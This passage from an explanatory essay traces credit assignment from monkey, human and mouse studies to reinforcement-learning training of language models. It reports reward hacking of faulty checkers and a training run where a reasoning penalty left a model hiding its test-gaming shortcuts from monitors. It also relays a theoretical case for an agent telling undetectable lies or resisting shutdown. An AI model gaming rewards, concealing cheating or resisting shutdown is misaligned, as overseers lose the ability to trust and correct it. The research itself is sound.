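One explanation for this mixture is that the brain has more than one way of assigning credit. *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain and the Role of Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingent Learning* (Walton and colleagues, 2010) gives evidence for this. Monkeys chose among three pictures whose chances of producing a reward changed over time. Healthy monkeys mostly credited a reward to the picture they had just chosen. Monkeys with damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, could still learn, but they spread the credit over other choices they had made around the same time. If one of these monkeys had chosen picture A repeatedly, then tried B and got a reward, it could become more likely to go back to A.

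Healthy people make similar mistakes on a smaller scale. In *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* (Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues, 2016), 30 people watched shapes cross a screen one at a time. They could select a shape for a small cost, and if the choice succeeded, the reward came three seconds later, often after they had made another choice. Rewards of a different colour also arrived at random, and the participants knew to ignore them.

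People mostly credited the correct choice, made about three seconds before the reward. But a reward also made them more likely to repeat a choice from the last 1.5 seconds, which could not have caused it. A choice from about four seconds earlier got no extra credit. A single fading trace cannot explain this pattern, because it would give the most credit to the latest choice and steadily less to earlier ones. Two kinds of learning together could explain it, one that uses the three-second rule and one that credits whatever has just happened.

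The participants also made the same mistake as the monkeys. When they chose one shape and got a reward, they gave some of the credit to a different shape if they had chosen that other shape often in the previous 30 trials. When random rewards were more frequent, they chose every kind of shape more often.

In brain scans of 23 of the participants, those whose lateral orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to the rewards they had earned gave less credit to recent or frequent choices. The strength of this relationship is uncertain with so few people, but the finding points to the same region that was damaged in the monkeys.

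In their second experiment, Jocham and colleagues gave participants different instructions about which choice caused each outcome. In some blocks of trials, they said it was the current choice, in others a choice one or two trials back, and in others they said the delay was unknown. The delay actually varied at random in every block. Participants credited the choice they were told was responsible, and when told the delay was unknown, they spread credit over several recent choices. So a false belief about the cause can direct credit to the wrong choice.

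Clearer feedback makes it easier to assign credit precisely. Maulhardt and colleagues had 142 people choose between objects, some of which gave a reward immediately and others two trials later. People who began with a version that showed the immediate and delayed rewards separately picked the better object 71% of the time, compared with 61% for those who began with a version that showed only the total. A model that credited just the two relevant choices fitted people's choices in the separate-rewards version better than an eligibility trace did, and participants seemed to use a mixture of the two methods.

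People also assign credit more precisely in some settings than in others. Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall (2023), in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, asked 28 people to invest up to $10 at a time with four partners, who returned different shares of the money. The same people also played a version with four slot machines that had the same payoffs. The researchers estimated the precision of credit assignment on a scale from 0, where each outcome changed the value of all four partners or machines equally, to 1, where it changed only the value of the relevant one. The average was 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for machines. Credit spread more to the other partners or machines after losses than after gains.

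In the scanner, people with higher scores had more distinct and consistent patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex (which includes the orbitofrontal cortex) for each partner or machine. This fits the view that a learner can credit a cause accurately only if it represents that cause separately from the alternatives. The result does not prove that view, because the researchers measured the patterns without changing them.

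### Dopamine and the TD error

These experiments show what gets credit, but not which brain signal changes the values. The best-known candidate is dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells release to influence others. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys closely resembles the TD error.

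An unexpected drop of juice produces a burst of firing. Once the monkey has learned that a cue comes before the juice, the burst occurs at the cue, and the juice itself has little effect. If the juice then fails to arrive, firing drops below its usual rate at the moment when it was due. The TD error gives the same pattern. Suppose γ is 1, the juice is worth 1, and the monkey has fully learned the cue:

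| Event | Reward + new value − old value | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |
| The cue | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Juice after the cue | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| No juice after the cue | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

If dopamine carries this error, researchers should be able to create misassigned credit by adding dopamine at the right moment. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) did this in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*. Their rats already knew that one cue predicted sugar, which would normally have blocked most learning about a second cue presented alongside the first. When the researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

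### How mice find the right movement

In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of stimulation to watch credit assignment as it happened. Each mouse wore a wireless motion sensor, and a computer sorted its movements into about 34 types. The researchers chose one type as the target, and whenever the mouse made that movement, a laser stimulated its dopamine cells for 0.6 seconds. There was no food, lever or signal, so the mouse could use only the timing of the dopamine to learn which movement triggered it.

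After 10 to 15 stimulations, the 15 mice were making the target movement noticeably more often. At first they also made more of the movements that resembled it or often came just before it. Movement sequences from the 1.2 seconds before the stimulation became more common, but those from after it did not. Over three days, these other movements declined and the target came to dominate. Ten control mice, whose dopamine cells did not respond to the laser, showed no such change.

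The early stage looks much like misassigned credit under an eligibility trace. The mice could correct it because the other movements often occurred without dopamine. When the researchers later gave the stimulation at random times, at about the same average rate, a learned movement became less common again. Dopamine that came regardless of behaviour did not sustain the habit, which is another difficulty for Skinner's explanation of the pigeons' rituals.

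In a harder version, the mouse had to make one movement and then, at any later time, a second one. Mice that usually made the two close together learned quickly. When the movements were usually far apart, the mice first homed in on the second one, which came right before the dopamine. They homed in on the first only after the gap had shortened. Fourteen of the 15 mice eventually learned the sequence. Credit reached the second movement before the first, just as the wait gained value before the cue in the earlier table.

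### Looking back from the reward

An animal meets far more sights and sounds than rewards, so predicting what will follow each sight or sound is a lot of work. The animal could instead wait for a reward and search its memory for what came before. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that brains learn this way. They call their model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In this theory, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause, rather than carrying a TD error.

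The model starts with how often a cue comes before a reward, P(cue | reward), and compares this with how often the cue is around anyway. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the calculation:

strength of the link = average memory of the cue at rewards − average memory of the cue at all times

The memory of a cue is an eligibility trace. If a tone is fresh in memory at 80% of rewards but only 10% of the time overall, it is strongly linked to reward. The cage walls are present at 100% of rewards but also 100% of the time overall, so the difference is 0 and they get no credit.

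The animal still needs to know what to expect when it hears the tone. As *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) explains, the model obtains this forecast from Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose an animal has heard a tone 50 times and had 100 rewards, 40 of which came after the tone. Then P(cue | reward) is 0.4. Rewards are twice as common as tones, so the forecast is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This is correct, because a reward followed 40 of the 50 tones.

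The two theories usually predict similar dopamine responses, and Jeong and colleagues report that simulations of their model also reproduce blocking and several other classic results. They therefore designed eleven tests on which the theories disagree, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region where earlier evidence for TD errors was strong. These are five of the tests:

| What the mice experienced | Usual TD prediction for dopamine or learning | ANCCR prediction | Result |
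|---|---|---|---|
| Their first drops of sugar water, at random times | Response starts high and falls slightly | Response rises | It rose |
| A longer wait than usual since the last drop | Weaker response to the next drop | Stronger response | Stronger |
| A second cue before the first cue's reward had arrived | A dip | A smaller rise than usual | A smaller rise |
| A familiar cue that no longer brought reward | Response fades as the mice stop licking for it | Response lasts longer than the licking | It lasted longer |
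| Two cues in a row, with dopamine suppressed from the second cue until the reward | No learning about the first cue | Learning about the first cue | All the mice learned |

The first result is especially hard for the TD account to explain. An unpredicted reward should produce the largest possible error, so the response should not grow from there. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were probably not still learning to like the sugar.

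Jeong and colleagues also looked for a dopamine burst that moved gradually back from the reward to the cue during training, as the TD error can in a chain of states. They did not find one, although Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift earlier that year.

But TD learning needs a list of states, and nobody knows which states a mouse distinguishes. Jeong and colleagues accept that TD learning might fit their data with a different choice of states, but they argue that the theory is untestable unless its defenders specify the states in advance.

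### Credit as information about timing

Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, also doubt that learning depends on repeated pairings. They propose that animals measure time, count rewards and compare rates. A cue is informative if it signals that rewards are about to come faster:

informativeness = reward rate after the signal / overall reward rate

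In one arrangement, rats got food pellets at an average rate of 3 a minute, except during a long tone, when they got none. Because the tone was on for 80% of the session, the overall rate was 0.6 a minute. The end of the tone therefore had an informativeness of 3/0.6 = 5. Across many such arrangements, the number of rewards the rats needed before they behaved differently with and without the tone was roughly

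number of rewards = 255 / (informativeness − 1)

That is about 64 rewards when the informativeness is 5, and 510 when it is 1.5. An informativeness of 1 means the signal makes no difference to the rate, so the rats should never learn. Data from pigeons learning about a signal for food fitted nearly the same line.

This account divides credit using the fact that rates add up. If pellets come once a minute in the chamber and three times a minute when a tone is on, the chamber gets credit for one a minute and the tone for the other two. A learner can work this out only if it has experienced the chamber without the tone. If the two always occur together, more than one division fits the total rate, so the learner cannot separate them, just as the linear TD rule cannot separate the socks from the preparation.

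In mice that had learned a similar task, dopamine dropped when the tone began and jumped when it ended. A TD error would do the same, because the value of the situation changes at both points. But Balsam and colleagues argue that TD models also predict a gradual rise in dopamine as the end of the tone gets closer, and they did not see one.

The time between rewards also matters in the ANCCR model. According to *Duration between rewards*, the amount an animal learns from each reward is proportional to the gap between rewards. If the gap is ten times as long, the animal gets a tenth as many rewards in an hour but learns about ten times as much from each, so it learns about the same amount overall. The TD rule with a fixed learning rate α does not predict this, but a version whose learning rate depended on the gap could.

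### The replies

Eric Garr and colleagues found support for the causal view in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*. They taught rats that two cues predicted two different foods, then also gave them one of the foods without any cue. The rats became less interested in the cue for that food. A model that learns causal relationships matched the changes in dopamine better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

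Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended TD learning in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, using a similar experiment with an added comparison. Thirty mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time. Some of the mice then got extra water without warning. Others got the same amount of extra water, but a new odour, C, always came before it.

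| Condition | Chance of water after odour A | Chance of water on other trials | Licking in response to odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 75% | 0% | Steady |
| Extra water without warning | 75% | 50% | Fell |
| Extra water after odour C | 75% | 50% | Did not fall |

The dopamine response to odour A also fell a lot when the extra water came without warning, but much less when odour C preceded it. The chances of water and the proportion of rewards that follow odour A are the same in the last two rows, so neither can explain the difference.

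The TD error at an odour depends on how much better things become when the odour arrives. Suppose the value of odour A is 0.7 and the value of waiting between trials is 0.1, so the error is 0.6. If water may also arrive without warning between trials, the value of waiting might rise to 0.4. The error would then fall to 0.3, even though the odour is worth as much as before. When odour C announces the extra water, water never arrives without warning, so the value of waiting rises less.

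This explanation works only if the model has the right states. A TD model with no states for the time between trials predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the wait perfectly predicted a fall in both. The model that fit best assumed that the mouse grows more confident that the next trial is about to start. Qian and colleagues partly answered the complaint about flexibility by training neural networks on the same odours and rewards, using only TD errors. The networks developed similar states without anyone specifying them.

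A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the results reaffirm the TD account. But the results apply most directly to the effect of extra rewards. The growing response to a mouse's first drops of sugar water, for example, needs a separate explanation.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends retrospective learning by arguing that mice may treat odours A and C as a single kind of cue if they learn that both lead to the same water. Every reward would still follow a cue of that kind, so looking back from the rewards would not weaken the link. This is plausible, and Qian and colleagues' own networks responded to the two odours in nearly the same way. An experiment that paired the odours with clearly different rewards could help test the idea, because the mice would have less reason to group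 them.

### How each theory would get credit wrong

All three theories allow misassigned credit, but they differ in what would produce it and what would correct it:

| Theory | An irrelevant cue gains credit if | It loses the credit if |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | It was active, or recently active, when things turned out better than the forecast | It is active when things turn out worse than the forecast |
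| ANCCR | It comes before rewards more often than its overall frequency would lead one to expect | Rewards arrive without it |
| Information about timing | Rewards come faster when it is present | Rewards come at the same rate with and without it |

Suppose a student has worn the striped socks to ten exams and passed them all, then wears them to ten more and fails them all. Under the TD rule, each unexpected failure lowers the value of the socks. The ANCCR model keeps the link between passes and socks, because the socks still came before every pass and P(socks | pass) stays at 1. Its predicted chance of passing with the socks falls to 10/20, or 0.5, because the socks are now twice as common as passes. If the student then passes five exams without the socks, P(socks | pass) falls to 10/15, or 0.67. Under the linear TD rule, those five passes would not directly change the value of the socks,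 because the student wasn't wearing them.

Under any of these theories, a confounder such as the hidden timer that controlled the lamp could still mislead a learner. The lit lamp comes before food more often than chance, so the ANCCR model would link the two. The lamp is also informative, because food comes more often when it is lit. Like the TD learner, a learner of either kind that only watched could wrongly expect the switch to bring food. In the ANCCR model's name, "causal" means that a cue precedes reward more often than chance, which is a weaker claim than Pearl's, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened.

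The leaf game does not show which of the three theories is right either. Each side of the screen came before about half of the rewards, so all three theories predict that a learner would treat the sides as equal in the long run. But a learner that gives extra weight to recent experience will usually favour whichever side has recently come before more rewards, whether it predicts forward from the choice or looks back from the coin.

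Two of Jeong and colleagues' experiments with mice come closest to testing the lucky-socks case. The dopamine response to a cue faded faster when they added rewards without the cue than when they stopped the rewards, as the ANCCR model predicts. But in Qian and colleagues' TD model, extra rewards shrink the response to a cue without reducing the cue's value, so a smaller response need not mean that the cue has lost credit. Licking may be no better as a measure, because *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reports that when researchers add rewards, the amount an animal licks follows its dopamine response to the cue rather than the cue's value.

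## Misassigned credit in the training of language models

Engineers who train a language model choose its learning rule and can search the training records, whereas neuroscientists have to infer a brain's learning rule from behaviour and dopamine. If the model picks up an odd habit, the engineers therefore have a better chance of finding out whether the reward favoured it, the training method credited it by mistake, or it spread from a setting where it earned reward to others where it didn't.

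A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. The reward often comes only at the end, when a program checks the final answer or another model rates the whole response, so training has to use one number to adjust thousands of choices.

### How PPO and GRPO divide the credit

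PPO trains a critic alongside the language model. After each token, the critic estimates the reward that the finished answer will get. As *TPPO* (2026) explains, a token's true advantage is the change it makes in the chance of eventual success. PPO estimates this from TD errors. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, each TD error is the change in the critic's estimate or, for the last token, the reward minus the estimate before it. As with an eligibility trace, λ sets how much each token shares in the later errors:

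credit = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a correct four-token answer earns a reward of 1, and the critic's estimates before each token are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Token | TD error | Credit with λ = 0.5 | Credit with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The third token made success less likely, but it still gains credit in the last two columns because the answer recovered. If the critic is accurate, λ = 1 gives each token the right credit on average, since good and bad luck later in the answer cancel out. But with λ = 0.95, a TD error 100 tokens later is given only 0.6% of its full weight. If the critic's estimate doesn't fall until the end of a long answer, well after a fatal mistake, most of the negative credit goes to the last few tokens.

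Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets the score

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

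If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score. A positive score makes the token more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

GRPO is similar to REINFORCE, with the group's average reward as the baseline. Unlike TD learning, it doesn't estimate values, so it never corrects an earlier estimate with a later one. It still has to divide credit among the parts of an answer, and it credits them all equally. A mistake that the model later corrects therefore gains as much as the step that solved the problem. *ProCAP* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that work over many turns, where harmful turns gain credit in successful attempts and useful turns lose it in failed ones. If every answer in a group earns the same reward,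 their scores relative to the average are all 0, and the group provides no information about the task.

In practice, GRPO does not always change tokens' probabilities equally, because it limits how far one round of updates can move each one. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that this limit, called clipping, does not depend on how much each action contributed to the outcome.

### When a verbal habit gains credit

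Suppose a model begins half of its answers with "Let's see", and the phrase has no effect on whether they are correct. In the group of four, the scores add up to 0, so the overall push on the phrase is the sum of the scores of the answers that contain it.

| Answers that begin with the phrase | Sum of their scores | Effect on the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct answers | +2 | More likely |
| One correct and one wrong | 0 | None |
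| Both wrong answers | −2 | Less likely |

If exactly two of the four answers contain the phrase, there is a 1 in 6 chance that they are the two correct ones. In that case, the phrase gains credit by coincidence, like the lamp that happened to be lit when food arrived.

Over many groups, these pushes average out. If each answer has an even chance of containing the phrase, the total push is typically about 10 in one direction or the other after 100 groups, and about 100 after 10,000. If the phrase instead appears in 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the average push is 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2 per group, which adds up to 20 after 100 groups and 2,000 after 10,000. Over a long training run, a small but steady correlation therefore contributes far more to the total push than chance does.

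These figures assume that the phrase stays about equally common. In real training, each push changes how often the model uses it. If a run of luck makes the phrase almost universal, all four answers in most groups will contain it, and their scores will sum to 0. Like the agent that always turned in a circle, the model then has almost no experience of answering without the phrase.

Lucky guesses matter most when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it a score of about +3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26. The correct answer may be a guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that always answering "2" without reasoning would be right for 2.69% of one set of mathematics problems. When such a guess follows faulty reasoning, GRPO makes that reasoning more likely too.

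A correlation can also arise because something earlier in the answer affects both the phrase and the reward. Suppose the model solves some problems by algebra and others by trial and error, and algebra works more often. If the model writes "Notice that" mostly in algebraic answers, correct answers will contain the phrase more often, even if it does nothing. The scores of algebraic answers with the phrase make the model more likely to write it. But algebraic answers without the phrase succeed just as often, and their scores make the model more likely to leave it out. On average the two effects cancel. This is an example of Schulte and Poupart's result about learning from one's own actions, because the learner has access to the text so far, which determines the chance of each next token.

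Apart from side effects such as clipping, a habit that grows steadily under GRPO usually does so because it actually raises the reward. It may do this by improving the answer or by exploiting the way answers are scored. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", only 0.6% of the trained model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. When the word was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the word raised the reward and how often the model used it at the start of training. A word that triggered the checker's error only half the time did not raise the reward enough for the model to exploit it.

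Similar things happen with ordinary judges. In another experiment in the survey, the judge was a language model that tended to accept phrases that sounded like the start of an argument. By the end of training, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:". In both experiments, the training method correctly identified what earned the reward, but the reward itself was flawed.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

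OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's released models came to mention goblins and gremlins more often, mostly in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% and mentions of gremlins by 52%. Both became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

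OpenAI had used a special reward to train this personality. To find out whether the reward caused the habit, the company compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words. This steady correlation, like the one in the previous example, made the habit grow.

The first fault was therefore in the reward, which was meant to encourage playful writing but favoured particular words. The comparison leaves some doubt about whether the words themselves raised the scores or playful answers just contained more of them. A more direct test would be to replace "goblin" with a plainer word and score the same answer again.

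The second fault was in how the habit spread. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy setting, so it gave no evidence about ordinary answers. Yet as creature words became more common under that setting, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The model should have learned at most that creature words were rewarded under one setting, but it learned a much more general habit. This resembles the way value leaks between similar states in a neural network.

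Later training may have strengthened the habit even without the original reward. OpenAI reused some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. Some of those answers mentioned goblins, so training on them made goblins more common in later answers. The company also found that its models overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

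Correcting a reward does not undo what a model has already learned from it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to discourage these mentions.

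### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing what the user asked. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such cheating was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

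Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives a fuller account of a small run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

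If shortcuts increased as much as those signs did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the drop in incriminating words would have formed a much too favourable impression.

A penalty can do this. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a shortcut earns 0.5 more than an honest attempt and the penalty is 1. The penalty applies to 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 30% of those it does not.

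| Behaviour | Average gain over an honest attempt |
|---|---|
| Take the shortcut and mention it | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 |
| Take the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Make an honest attempt | 0 |

Under these rewards, the best policy is not to mention the shortcut. So the fault in Google's case was mainly in the reward, as in the earlier example of a supervisor who penalises only the lies it detects.

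Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the claim that the penalty caused the decline. Both runs were small, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

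### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards provide a cleaner test of credit assignment because nothing the model writes can affect them. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a fraction f of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction g of correct ones. On average, a correct answer then earns more than an incorrect one by

J = 1 − f − g

When J is positive, errors that are independent of everything else in the answer should mostly slow learning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% after training with correct rewards. But one of the Llama models collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. If a coin toss decides the reward, f and g are both 0.5 and J is 0, so the model should learn nothing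 about mathematics.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found otherwise when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The first version of the paper by Shao and colleagues gives these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
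| Nothing (the reward was random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

One proposed explanation for the result with random rewards involves clipping. Suppose updates can raise or lower a token's probability by at most 20% of its value before clipping blocks further pushes in that direction. For a token with a probability of 90%, the upper limit would be 108%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so clipping never blocks upward pushes on this token, but it blocks downward pushes once the probability falls below 72%. A token with a probability of 1% has limits of 1.2% and 0.8%, so clipping can block pushes in both directions. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the downward pushes on high-probability tokens, so habits that were already common tend to become more common.

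One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math was to reason by writing computer code, without running it. With spurious rewards, the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to more than 90%. Rewards that improved Qwen models often failed to improve others, such as Llama3 and OLMo2. Shao and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' habits before this training.

Later researchers have questioned what the gains mean. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the test with random rewards, reversed rewards and rewards for a popular wrong answer. It attributed the gains to MATH-500 answers that Qwen had memorised, and found no meaningful gain on newly generated calculations that could not have been in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

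Memorisation may not fully explain why scores rise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, 2026) finds that clipping with spurious rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this is not enough to improve them. The paper also offers a mathematical model of how spurious rewards could help even when the test questions have not leaked into the training data. Researchers therefore agree more on whether scores can rise than on why they do.

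This case comes closest of the three to misassigned credit. The reward was deliberately useless, but that alone would not favour one habit over another. If Shao and colleagues are right about clipping, the update rule made code reasoning more common even though code reasoning had not caused any reward. The higher test scores do not make the credit correct, because they depended on what Qwen already tended to do, and perhaps on what it had memorised.

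### Measuring what training selects

In all three cases, researchers worked out the cause after the habit had appeared. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, aims to make such explanations more exact. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research on a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They report that experiments with several training pipelines and models support the framework. They hope developers can use these measurements to address the cause of an unwanted trait instead of only its symptoms, and to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

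*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is one of those qualitative arguments. It uses a causal diagram to work out which patterns of thought training will favour, and combines this with how likely each pattern was to begin with. The goblins mainly illustrate the effect of training, since a reward favoured them, while the code reasoning illustrates the effect of initial likelihood, since it was already common in Qwen.

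The sum of scores in the group of four is a simple measure of one training pressure, the link between a habit and above-average reward. It would have detected the creature words under the Nerdy setting but missed their spread to ordinary answers, where no reward favoured them. It would also have averaged 0 for code reasoning under random rewards. A full account of why a trait grew therefore has to include the spread from other contexts and the side effects of the update rule.

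Any such measurement also depends on someone choosing the right trait. OpenAI included goblins in its first check for verbal habits only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked that they be checked.

### Credit for individual steps

In 2026 many researchers tried to replace GRPO's single score with separate credit for each step. The simplest approach keeps the score for the whole attempt and adds a correction for each step. *ProCAP* requires these corrections to average zero, so they change how the credit is divided among the steps but not the total. For example, if a successful attempt has a score of +1 and four turns of equal length, and the corrections are +0.6, +0.3, −1.5 and +0.6, the turns get 1.6, 1.3, −0.5 and 1.6. The average is still 1, but training now makes the harmful third turn less likely.

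Two existing methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, correct credit by comparing the outcomes of different attempts that passed through the same state. This uses real results, but it works only if attempts reach the same state often enough. *DRACO* (2026) scores each step separately, using lists of criteria that change during training. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) gives a step more credit if later reasoning uses its information and it contributes to the final answer. It aims to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. *DTCA* (2026) adapts credit assignment to diffusion language models, which do not write their tokens in order, by measuring how much the model's confidence improves after it settles on each token.

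Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use a reward model, a network trained to score answers. They calculate which small changes at each position would raise the reward model's score, and give a token more weight if GRPO is about to push it in a similar direction. The method did better than GRPO in all four settings tested, across two model families. Each token's credit keeps the sign of the answer's overall score, so a mistake in a successful answer may gain less credit than the other tokens but is not penalized.

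Better credit assignment may bring only small gains in absolute terms where GRPO itself adds little. In one comparison in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, ordinary GRPO raised a small Qwen model's average over eight mathematics tests from 38.9 to 42.8, and a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation reached 42.5. It may help more in long tasks with many actions, where a single score gives less information about each action.

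Step-level credit can also introduce its own mistakes. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a fixed model to estimate the probability that each step is good, and adds the resulting credit to the usual score. Rating a fifty-step attempt takes only a few seconds, and the method provides a signal even when every attempt in the group has failed. But it compares each step with all the others in the group, even those taken in different situations. Suppose an online shopping agent's searches are rated 0.8 on average and its purchases 0.4. Training would then make searching more likely everywhere, including when the agent has found the right product and should buy it. The paper recommends checking for this problem before any update.

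The ratings themselves can also be wrong. Models that score individual steps may base their scores more on how the reasoning sounds than on whether it is valid. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers used GRPO to train a language model against such a scorer, and 43% of the improvement in its reward disappeared when they rephrased its answers.

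## Misassigned credit as a source of unintended goals

The goblins in ChatGPT did little harm. Steven Byrnes is concerned with a different kind of system, one that makes plans and carries them out. Misassigned credit could give such a system a goal that nobody chose.

### From credit to goals

Byrnes's argument in *The technical alignment problem* comes down to four steps:

1. An agent that plans has to compare plans before any reward arrives, so it relies on the value of the concepts in each plan.
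2. Updates like TD learning put that value there, by crediting the concepts that were active when earlier rewards came.
3. Several different assignments of value can fit the same history of rewards.
4. A new plan can separate concepts that always occurred together before. The agent then acts on whichever assignment it happened to learn, which may not be the one its designer wanted.

The earlier example of a supervisor who catches every lie shows how this could happen. If each lie brings a reward of −1, the linear rule can settle on any weights for "lying" and "getting caught lying" that add up to −1. Suppose the system then considers an undetectable lie that would achieve something it values at 0.7.

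| Weight of lying | Weight of getting caught | Value of the undetectable lie |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.7 |

All three versions of the system made the same forecasts in training, but only the one in the first row would reject the lie.

Byrnes thinks a capable system is especially prone to this. Intelligence largely consists of having new ideas, and a system can value a new idea only by matching parts of it to old ones. The mistake could also be serious, because very different goals can lead to the same dangerous behaviour. A system whose goal is to cure cancer, for example, has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

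*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the last two steps. It proves that if the training situations fit two goals equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other situations. In particular, an agent may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training. The proof does not show how often this will happen.

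### Inner alignment and ambiguous rewards

Byrnes calls a system inner-aligned if the value it gives a plan agrees with the reward the plan would bring, and outer-aligned if its rewards agree with what the designer wants. A system with both properties would try to do what its designer intended. The terms come from a 2019 paper about a different setup, in which a process like evolution produces the learner, so other writers may use them differently.

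Failures of inner alignment are also called goal misgeneralization. The system acts competently in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the system receives a poor substitute for the intended goal.

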